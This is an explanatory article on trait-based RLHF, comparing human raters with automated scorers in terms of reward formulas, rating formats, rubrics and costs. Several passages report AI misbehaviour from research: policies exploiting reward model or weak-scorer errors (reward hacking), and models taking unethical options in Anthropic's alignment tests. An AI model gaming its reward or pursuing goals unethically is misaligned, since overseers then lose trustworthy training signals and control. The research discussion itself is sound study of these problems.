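# Human raters and automated scorers in trait-based RLHF: what is gained and lost by replacing people

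## What is trait-based RLHF, and where do human raters come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for goals that nobody can state as a formula, such as a helpful tone or the right amount of caution. In trait-based RLHF, each response gets separate scores for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (openness to correction), and the training reward combines those scores. The term refers to a family of pipelines that work this way rather than to one standard method. The scores may come from human raters or from an automated scorer, which is a second model.

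### The RLHF loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

In the second step, the developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. Most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They train it on the raters' choices until it can predict how much people would like a new response to a new prompt.

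In the third step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new responses. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that chases its scores too far can end up exploiting its mistakes. The usual objective, which Liu and colleagues give, therefore includes a brake:

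$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from the first step, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this step, adds another limit. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that PPO reuses a batch of responses for several updates, but changing the probability of any response by more than a set factor, say 20%, brings no further improvement in the training objective.

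### Splitting the score into traits

In an ordinary comparison, a rater gives one overall verdict. The rater may prefer an answer for its accuracy or its politeness, but the label doesn't record the reason. Similarly, *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that reward models with a single output are hard to debug because they combine mixed preferences into one number.

A trait-based pipeline scores each quality of a response separately. For example, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to comment on stories using three reward models fitted to human ratings, one each for a comment's priority, specificity and actionability.

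Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, so the scores have to come together again. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score for trait $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Suppose a project cares about three traits, and two responses to the same prompt receive these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Trait | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
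| Truthfulness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warmth | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.76** | **0.68** |

The sum is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.76 for A and 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.68 for B. Training favours A, even though B is warmer.

The training algorithm receives only 0.76 and 0.68. Those two numbers don't show that A's lead comes entirely from truthfulness, or that the responses tie on corrigibility, so the gap between them carries no information about that trait. A third response, C, with 1.0 for truthfulness, 0.2 for corrigibility and 1.0 for warmth would also get a reward of 0.76, though a project that put corrigibility on its list would presumably not want to treat A and C as equals. The ranking also depends on the weights, which no rater supplied. B overtakes A if warmth counts for more than twice as much as truthfulness.

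Longer lists make this worse. *STAGE* (2026), a study of training on many criteria at once, includes a baseline that weights fifteen criteria equally, so a response can fail one completely and lose less than 7% of the available reward. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a harsher rule. The reward is the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks, on format, length and diversity, so a single failure brings it to zero. If the project above took the minimum of its three trait scores, C would drop to 0.2, which is probably right, but A and B would tie at 0.6 and the reward would no longer reflect their difference in truthfulness. Any rule that returns one number loses some information like this, which is a good reason to keep the separate scores.

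### Four jobs that people can hold

Someone had to choose truthfulness, corrigibility and warmth as the traits and decide that warmth should count for a fifth of the total. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports training on fifteen traits that the researchers drew from recurring worries in the alignment literature. In their post on the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues call the traits a starting point for research and say that the wider question of which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input". People chose the list, and a better scorer would not have improved it.

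The next step is to define a trait such as "truthfulness" in terms a scorer can apply. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an early dataset of human trait ratings, contractors received guidelines that defined each attribute and the criteria for every rating level, with worked examples. They also took a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. Jagadeesh and colleagues attached a rubric, or list of criteria, to each training conversation. In one conversation, a user drafting a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the model cited earlier is real. The criteria include clearly retracting the claim and avoiding invented citations.

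Scoring means applying the definitions to each response. It is most of the work, and it is what people usually mean by "human feedback."

The last job is checking whether the trained model has the traits. Anthropic used what it called character training to give Claude 3, its 2024 model, traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Lambert quotes the company as saying the process "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior".

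Replacing raters automates the scoring but leaves the other three jobs unchanged. Anthropic's character training is one example. In an interview quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell says she wrote the traits herself. The model then generated relevant user queries, answered them and ranked its own answers against the traits. She compares the method to constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by written principles, but says character training works "without any human data". A person still chose and defined every trait, and other people checked the result.

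### What human trait ratings look like

The best-documented public example of human scoring is from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Raters marked each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated every response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. The contractor Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters. Strict quality control excluded around half of all the ratings from the final dataset.

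The raters' work also helped shape the definitions. While collecting the ratings, the team had to decide whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear. Such questions tend to come up when people apply a definition to real responses, so a project without raters needs another way to find them.

The five scores were not independent, though. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, so a rater who marked a response high on one almost always marked it high on the other. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 because the models that wrote the responses rarely produced incoherent text. Verbosity was more useful because its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.06. A reward model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to score a response higher just for being long. Splitting a score into traits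 helps when the traits vary independently in the data, and a project can check this with a modest number of ratings before it commits to a long list.

Rating each trait separately also lets researchers reuse the data in ways that overall verdicts would not allow. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), for example, uses the same HelpSteer2 ratings to define several different preference targets and tests whether a model can steer toward each.

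### From ratings to a reward model

There are two standard ways to turn human judgments into a reward model. With ratings, the natural choice is regression. Wang and colleagues gave their reward model five outputs, one per attribute, and trained it to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the human scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

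Here $K$ is the number of traits, $s_k$ is the human score for trait $k$, and $\hat{s}_k$ is the model's prediction. If human raters scored a response 3 for correctness and the model predicts 2.5, that trait adds 0.25 to the sum.

With comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

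$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 means an even chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 means the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training minimizes $L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which pushes the preferred response's reward above the other's.

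The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 4 on one prompt need not be better than a reward of 2 on another. Regression scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a 4 for correctness means the same on every prompt. This matters when measuring how truthful a response is rather than which of two is more truthful. Comparisons can still be used in trait-based RLHF if the question names the trait. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) trains a "trait preference model" on comparisons made under principles that target specific problematic traits.

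Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings, often keeping ratings as extra information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches directly by collecting comparisons for prompts and responses that already had ratings. It measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7, nearly the same as the 93.0 for a regression on helpfulness alone. Regression on all five attributes scored 92.4, so using all the traits lowered accuracy only slightly on this benchmark. However, RewardBench tests overall preference, so a good score does not establish that the individual trait scores are accurate.

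The two formats also provide different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time, so a five-point scale misses distinctions that people can make. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the helpfulness regression scored 93.7, higher than either method alone.

Trait ratings are expensive, which is a reason to rely more on cheaper comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers some theoretical support for this. If overall scores and combined trait scores correlate positively, a high overall score guarantees a minimum level for the average of the trait scores. It doesn't guarantee a minimum for each trait. Response C, for example, has a good average of 0.73 despite scoring 0.2 for corrigibility.

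### Whose judgments the reward rests on

Even in ordinary RLHF, people do little of the scoring once a reward model exists. In one HelpSteer2 experiment, Wang and colleagues had their model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all 200,000, more than nine times as many as people had rated. The experiment used a method related to reinforcement learning that trains on the best and worst response to each prompt. The same reward model also supplied the rewards in the team's PPO run. In both cases the final score was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The team chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts.

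A model does most of the scoring either way, so a project that drops its human raters replaces one source of standards with another. HelpSteer2's standards came from about 1,000 English speakers in the United States who followed NVIDIA's guidelines. They lacked coding expertise, so the team filtered out prompts that contained code. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an automated scorer supplies the judgments instead, and the standards come from whatever it learned in its own training and the instructions someone wrote for it. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and rely on AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models, and that the exact mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

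## How does a model score traits in place of a person?

An automated scorer is usually a general-purpose language model prompted with a definition of the trait, the conversation so far and the response or responses to judge. Developers can ask it to rank several responses, rate a single response on a scale, or mark each item on a list of criteria as met or unmet. These formats provide different information for training and fail in different ways.

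### Ranking responses by how well they fit a trait

The character training behind Claude 3 relied on ranking. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the procedure. Researchers first wrote a list of traits as statements in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". The rest ran on Claude's own output:

1. Claude wrote messages that a person might send and that bear on a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
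2. With the traits in front of it, Claude wrote several different responses to each message.
3. Claude ranked its responses to each message by how well they fit the traits.
4. The developers trained a preference model, which is a reward model fitted to comparisons, on the rankings.

A ranking of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons. Each can go into the Bradley-Terry loss as a human comparison would.

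The scorer receives a trait description, a message and a set of responses, and it ranks the responses. The ranking doesn't show whether any of them is good. If they all flatter the user, one still comes first, and training favours it. The ranking also doesn't show how much better one response is than another. This could matter in Anthropic's procedure because Claude was shown the traits when it wrote each response. The responses may therefore have been quite similar, and small differences in style could have decided the ranking.

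Claude also writes the messages, responds to them and ranks the responses, so a gap in its understanding of a trait can affect all three steps. Suppose Claude's idea of honesty left out admitting uncertainty. It would rarely write messages that test for that, rarely admit uncertainty in its responses, and not penalize the omission when ranking them. A human rater might notice the gap while ranking. In Anthropic's procedure, researchers check later, by looking at how each trait has changed the model's behaviour. The post doesn't report how often Claude's rankings matched a person's, and Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes character training as "largely unexplored in the public literature" as of mid-2026. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well the ranking step worked.

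Anthropic's methods have changed since then, but they still include ranking. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce training conversations, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, whereas the new one explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes. A model that ranks responses against it therefore has more guidance than a one-sentence trait provides.

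*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent alignment training at Anthropic, which combines documents about the constitution, supervised examples of good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. To produce one set of examples, Claude reviewed each draft response alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit, without giving it a score. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, about nineteen times the rate with rewriting.

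### Rating one response on a scale

To rate a response directly, the scorer needs the conversation, the response, and a definition of the trait, preferably with a description of each level. It returns a number, so ratings can show that every response to a prompt is poor, which a ranking can't do.

The simplest approach is to use the number that the scorer prints, but this throws information away. Before a language model prints anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including each digit on the scale. Suppose a scorer rates a response's truthfulness from 1 to 5 and puts a probability of 0.2 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. The most likely output is 4. The expected score weights each number by its probability:

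$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_{s} s\,p(s) = (0.2 \times 3) + (0.5 \times 4) + (0.3 \times 5) = 4.1$$

For a second response, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The most likely output is again 4, but the expected score is 4.3, slightly higher than the first response's.

When a provider doesn't give access to token probabilities, developers can ask for the score many times and average the results, but this takes a lot of calls. Scores for the first response have a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than the gap between the two responses. Averaging a hundred scores reduces the standard error to 0.07. With token probabilities, developers can compute the exact average from one call.

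Averaging of either kind removes only noise, so a scorer that overrates confident answers will overrate them just as much in the expected score. The expected score can also hide uncertainty. A scorer that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 gives an expected score of 3, the same as a scorer that puts all its probability on 3. A project that stores the probabilities as well as the average can find such cases and send them to a person.

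Ties matter because most training methods learn from differences between responses. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, show how badly a coarse scale can hurt. They trained models to express chosen levels of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in natural dialogue. For each of 200 random personality profiles, the model wrote five candidate utterances. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rated each candidate's naturalness and estimated the personality it expressed. The reward combined the two:

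$$r(y) = \nu(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{RMSE}\big(\hat{b}(y),\, b\big)$$

Here $\nu(y)$ is the naturalness of utterance $y$, $b$ is the target profile, and $\hat{b}(y)$ is the profile that the scorer estimates from the utterance. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, measures the typical gap between the two profiles across the five traits, and $\lambda$ sets how much that gap counts. An utterance loses reward for expressing a trait, such as extraversion, either more or less strongly than the target.

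The candidates with the highest and lowest rewards formed a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. If all candidates had the same reward, the profile produced no pair.

The scorer rated naturalness from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to steps of 25 on a 100-point scale. When they set $\lambda$ to 0, so that only naturalness counted, all five candidates tied for 163 of the 200 profiles, leaving 37 usable pairs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gave 198 pairs, because the trait term varies in much smaller steps. Suppose two candidates tie at 75 for naturalness and match the target on four traits, but miss the fifth by 10 and 20 points. Their errors are about 4.5 and 8.9, so their rewards are 70.5 and 66.1.

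The model trained on 37 pairs scored 19.4 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 43.0 for the model trained on 198 pairs, even though its reward measured only naturalness. Cho and colleagues attribute the drop to the lost pairs, which is plausible. Their standard DPO run has 200 steps of eight pairs each, which would repeat each of the 37 pairs about 43 times, compared with about eight times for each of the 198. The 37-pair model's utterances also averaged only 12.3 tokens, compared with 36.3 for the 198-pair model, so the few remaining pairs may have rewarded brevity.

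But the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. If both runs drew on similar candidates, around 160 of the 198 pairs came from profiles where every candidate had the same naturalness rating. In those pairs, only the trait term separated the better utterance from the worse one, so they contained no judgment of naturalness. Yet naturalness rose from 37.5 before DPO to 43.0 after. A run with expected scores for naturalness would help, because it would break the ties with information about naturalness.

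Human raters on a five-point scale produce ties too, as HelpSteer2 showed, but a human dataset normally averages several raters' scores, which gives fractional values. A project that replaces three raters with one digit printed by a model loses that resolution unless it calculates a fractional score from the probabilities the model assigns to each digit.

### Checking a response against a rubric

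A rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. The scorer receives the conversation, the response and a list of criteria, and it returns a yes or no for each. A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The value $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty.

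This formula can give scores above the intended maximum of 1 when a criterion describes a fault and carries a negative weight. In the conversation where a user asks whether a turmeric trial that the model cited earlier is real, a project might give a weight of 5 to clearly retracting the claim, 3 to explaining how to look for real trials, and −2 to inventing a citation. If a response retracts the claim, doesn't explain how to look for trials and invents nothing, entering the weights as they stand gives 5/(5 + 3 − 2), or 0.83. A response that does everything right gets 8/6, or 1.33.

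Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by wording faults positively. "Invents a citation" at −2 becomes "avoids inventing a citation" at +2. A project that prefers to keep negative weights can get the same result with absolute values:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j(x,y) + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

For a negative criterion, $c_j$ is now 1 if the response commits the fault. The response above earns 5 for the retraction, 0 for the missing explanation and 2 for avoiding the fault:

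$$r = \frac{5 + 0 + 2}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.7$$

If the response had invented a citation, it would have scored 0.5, the same as one that never retracts the claim but passes the other two checks. As with trait scores, storing the verdicts separately lets readers tell the two cases apart.

A rubric's usual weakness is what it leaves out. A response that retracts the claim, explains how to find real trials and invents nothing would score a perfect 1.0 even if it also told the user that turmeric can replace prescribed medicine, because no criterion covers that advice. A person giving an overall rating would probably object to it anyway.

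Much therefore depends on who writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. In this setup a model took over much of the work of defining a good response as well as the scoring. The researchers then used different kinds of automated score to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts. They tested the results on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

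| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fixed general criteria, equally weighted | 0.25 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 0.25 |
| Criteria written for each prompt, weighted sum | 0.30 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 0.32 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with criteria written for each prompt | 0.32 |

GPT-4o wrote the criteria for the two rubric rewards that use prompt-specific criteria. When o3-mini wrote them instead, the weighted sum fell to 0.26 but the rating fell only to 0.31, so the rating depended less on which model wrote the criteria.

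The result for fixed criteria is the most relevant to trait-based RLHF, because a list of traits with one definition each is also a fixed set of criteria. In this experiment, fixed criteria did no better than asking for an overall rating, but writing criteria for each prompt did help. Jagadeesh and colleagues also used rubrics written for each prompt. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment concerned the quality of medical answers. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics.

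When rating with a rubric, the scorer receives all the criteria and their importance, then weighs them without a fixed formula. This beat the weighted sum, perhaps because fixed weights suit some prompts better than others. However, the scorer returns a single number, with no record of which criteria the response met. A project that needs separate trait scores could get one rating per trait, using only that trait's criteria.

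In a further test on rubric ratings, Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of the rubric. The full version scored 0.372, the version without weights 0.376, and the version without criteria for common faults 0.384. The scorer could apply its own weights in all three cases, so the result doesn't show that weights are unimportant in general. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful fault criteria are hard for a model to write because they require anticipating how another model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

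### Storing the scores or scoring live

Developers can collect automated scores before reinforcement learning begins and train a reward model on them, as in Anthropic's 2024 procedure. Or they can skip the reward model and call the scorer on every new response during training.

People can't rate responses as fast as a policy writes them, but an automated scorer can. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score responses as the policy wrote them, with 16 responses to each prompt. At that rate, one pass through 20,000 prompts produces 320,000 responses, and scoring each on 7 to 20 criteria requires between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts.

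The drawback of a stored set is that it goes out of date. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that the automated scorer would give and $\hat{r}(x,y)$ the reward model's prediction of it. The developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so the fitting process reduces this error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\Big[\big(\hat{r}(x,y) - s(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

After $t$ updates, the responses come from a different policy, $\pi_t$. The error that matters is now the reward model's average error over these new responses, and the original fit does not guarantee that it is small. The reward model may be unreliable on them even if it is very accurate on the kind of response the policy used to write.

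Suppose a project stores scores for 10,000 responses to users who point out a false claim. Nearly all of the responses include both an apology and a retraction, and only ten include a long apology without a retraction. A reward model trained on this set could easily learn to give apologies high scores. Reinforcement learning would then make apologies more common, including those without a retraction. If these empty apologies grow to 30% of the policy's output, the reward model will be scoring them after training on only ten examples like them. A live scorer with the rubric above would check each new response for a retraction and mark the criterion as unmet if there was none.

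Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse than ordinary drift would, because it moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. The penalty $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ slows this, but it also limits how far a trait can change. Developers can instead periodically score new responses and refit the reward model. Training on stored pairs has the same weakness, even without a reward model. In FATE-5, every pair came from the pre-DPO model, so the data could not correct habits the model picked up during training.

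A stored standard can also fail because the task has changed. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on transcripts in which an AI system could achieve its goal unethically but declines to. They first used a prompted language model to filter out transcripts where the system acted unethically. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misaligned behaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. Filtering by scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well.

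Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for this setting. A mismatch between the data and the task is a reasonable explanation, because Anthropic's alignment data at the time of Claude 4 was mostly ordinary chat, while these scenarios involved a system acting on its own with tools. But the researchers add that Claude itself had a similar problem, so calling Claude live with a vague question about good behaviour might also have failed. The prompted filter had an advantage because its question was narrow and covered only whether the system had taken the unethical option.

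Live scoring solves the problem of old data, but it doesn't improve the scorer's judgment, and a policy can learn to exploit a live scorer's errors too. Live scores are also harder to check before training. People can read a sample of scores from a stored set, correct the rubric and rescore everything before the policy trains on it. With live scoring, they can test the scorer in advance only on responses from earlier models, and by the time anyone reads a score from the run itself, the policy has usually already trained on it.

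## How much cheaper and faster is automated scoring?

A language model can usually score a response for a small fraction of what a person would charge. The saving depends on the model, the length of the text, and whether the human raters are crowdworkers or specialists. The price per score excludes the work of making the scorer usable, which can cost more than the scoring itself in a small project.

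### The price of one score

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made an early estimate using 2023 prices. The task was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. Each call read 830 tokens and wrote a 61-token explanation, and each pair needed two calls, with the summaries in opposite orders, because models tend to favour one position. The cost in dollars was therefore:

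$$2 \times \left(\frac{830}{1000} \times 0.03 + \frac{61}{1000} \times 0.06\right) \approx 0.057$$

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of human labeling from the rate of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so each comparison would cost $0.67, about twelve times the cost of using GPT-4. The estimate covers one person reading each example once, and excludes rater training, the higher pay of experts and the cost of setting up the model. GPT-4's price was also only a proxy, because the labels in the experiments came from Google's PaLM 2.

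The gap has generally widened since then. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, estimates that one preference costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. These are rough figures from a lecture, but his explanation is sensible: human labour costs stay roughly flat, while models of a given quality keep getting cheaper.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which people and GPT-5.2 answered the same two yes-or-no questions about German TikTok comments to identify hostility toward immigrants. Raters recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or $0.083 per comment. Several people rated some of the comments, so each human judgment cost about $0.05. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 per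 comment.

An expensive model can eliminate the saving. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a crowdworker cost of £0.41 per example for three judgments, or about $0.18 per judgment. It estimates a cost of at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model but $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming about 10,000 tokens per example.

| Source and model | One human judgment | One model judgment | Human price ÷ model price |
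|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 at 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 | about 12 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | $0.05 | $0.001 | about 50 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, self-hosted model | $0.18 | up to $0.0025 | at least 70 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.18 | $0.36 | 0.5 |

None of these tasks is trait scoring. Rubric scoring is closer, and Rao and Callison-Burch measured its cost in autumn 2026 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used three models from their vendors' fast, cheaper tiers to score 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, with one request per pair. A thousand scores cost about $0.37 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.83 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $4.10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes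 no text. Jev scored all 5,003 pairs for about six cents, or roughly one cent per thousand.

Human prices vary even more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgments of legal work from practising lawyers and valued their time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who supplied the lawyers. At those rates, the work was worth about $48,500, or $16 per judgment, although much of it was unpaid. Choosing between two documents took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring one against a rubric, so a project that needs only rankings can save a good deal without automation.

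Quality control also makes human raters more expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but used only the answers of those who passed their checks, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. They also warn against treating a provider's price as the true cost of a model, because running the models on a university cluster would have cost more than they spent. The provider's price is still what a project pays, but it could change.

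### From one score to a training run

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a run large enough to show what live scoring requires. They trained a small model on 12,519 medical prompts for five passes, with 16 responses to each prompt every time:

$$12{,}519 \times 5 \times 16 = 1{,}001{,}520 \text{ responses}$$

Suppose each response needed seven trait scores and a person took 30 seconds per score. The run would need about 7 million scores, or 58,400 hours of rating. Training took about a day and a half, so roughly 1,600 people would have had to be rating responses at all times. With eight responses per prompt instead of 16, the total would still be 29,200 hours.

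Thirty seconds per judgment is a reasonable assumption. Hakimi and colleagues' payments imply about 11 seconds per judgment for comments with a median length of 14 words. Raters in the pronoun study needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or 36 to 72 seconds per example. Scoring truthfulness could take much longer than 30 seconds if the rater has to look anything up.

In practice, though, people would score only a sample to train a reward model. Giving 10,000 responses seven scores each, at 30 seconds per score, would take 583 hours, about a hundredth of the time needed to score the whole run. This is the fairer figure to compare with automation.

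Hakimi and colleagues paid raters £9 an hour, or about $16 with platform fees. At that rate, the 583 hours needed to collect 70,000 scores, with one rating per trait, would cost $9,300. Having three people score every response would triple that. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid, automated scoring would produce the same 70,000 scores for between $26 and $290. The figures depend on the length of the responses, but people would still cost at least 30 times as much.

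Automated scoring is also much faster. Rao and Callison-Burch's 5,003 scores took 14 minutes with Luna, 16 with Gemini and 105 with DeepSeek. At those speeds, 70,000 scores would take between three hours and a day, and sending more requests at once would shorten this. Twenty people rating for four hours a day would need seven or eight working days to produce the same number.

Recruiting raters also takes time. The crowdworker studies in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* each finished within two days, but student raters, who worked for course credit, took several weeks. Buying preference data from a specialist company takes even longer. In his textbook, Lambert describes a "smaller" contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers have to book raters weeks ahead in high-demand fields such as coding, and they can expect to discard a larger share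 of the early batches while they and the company agree on what good data looks like.

Live automated scoring is feasible, but its cost isn't trivial. Seven million scores would cost about $2,600 with Luna and $29,000 with Gemini. They would take two weeks at the speed of Rao and Callison-Burch's Luna test, so the scorer would need far more capacity to keep up with training. Grading all the criteria in one call helps because the scorer reads each response only once. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, and their scorer still had to process almost eight responses a second on average.

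### What it costs to make a scorer usable

Before automated scoring can begin, someone has to write a rubric for each trait, so a seven-trait project needs seven. *PRISM-X* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score conversations for qualities such as sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Its rubric for each trait included a definition, two to four sub-dimensions, descriptions of what different scores mean, concrete signs to look for in the text, and notes on difficult cases.

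Most of this work would be needed without automation too, because human raters also need good definitions. Hakimi and colleagues copied their guidelines for human raters word for word into the model's prompt, and their comparison left out design costs for both the raters and the model. They had already revised the guidelines once, after a pilot in which raters answered a single broad question and their agreement was only 0.175, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They split the question in two, and the model's labels later proved much more useful with the split version as well.

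Validating the automated scorer is the larger added cost. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, grading a report with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost an average of $0.27. To check the grading, ten PhD-level annotators helped label 3,695 report-criterion pairs from 12 reports. Grading those 12 reports with the model would have cost about $3, so the human check must have cost far more, even at modest wages.

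A check can be much smaller, but then it gives less information. For *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), two volunteers rated ten tutoring sessions on ten traits, which made 200 ratings but only ten sessions per trait. If a scorer agrees with a person on eight out of ten sessions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Having two people score 100 responses on seven traits would take about 12 hours, or $190 at the Prolific rate.

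Better scorers also cost more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini but substantially more expensive, and they give cost as one reason projects often choose weak scorers. GPT-4o-mini was also much easier for the policy to exploit. To detect exploitation, they used a reference panel of three stronger models, kept out of training, to grade 300 test prompts at regular intervals. Over one run, this adds about 18,000 calls to more expensive models, though training used about a million calls to the cheaper one.

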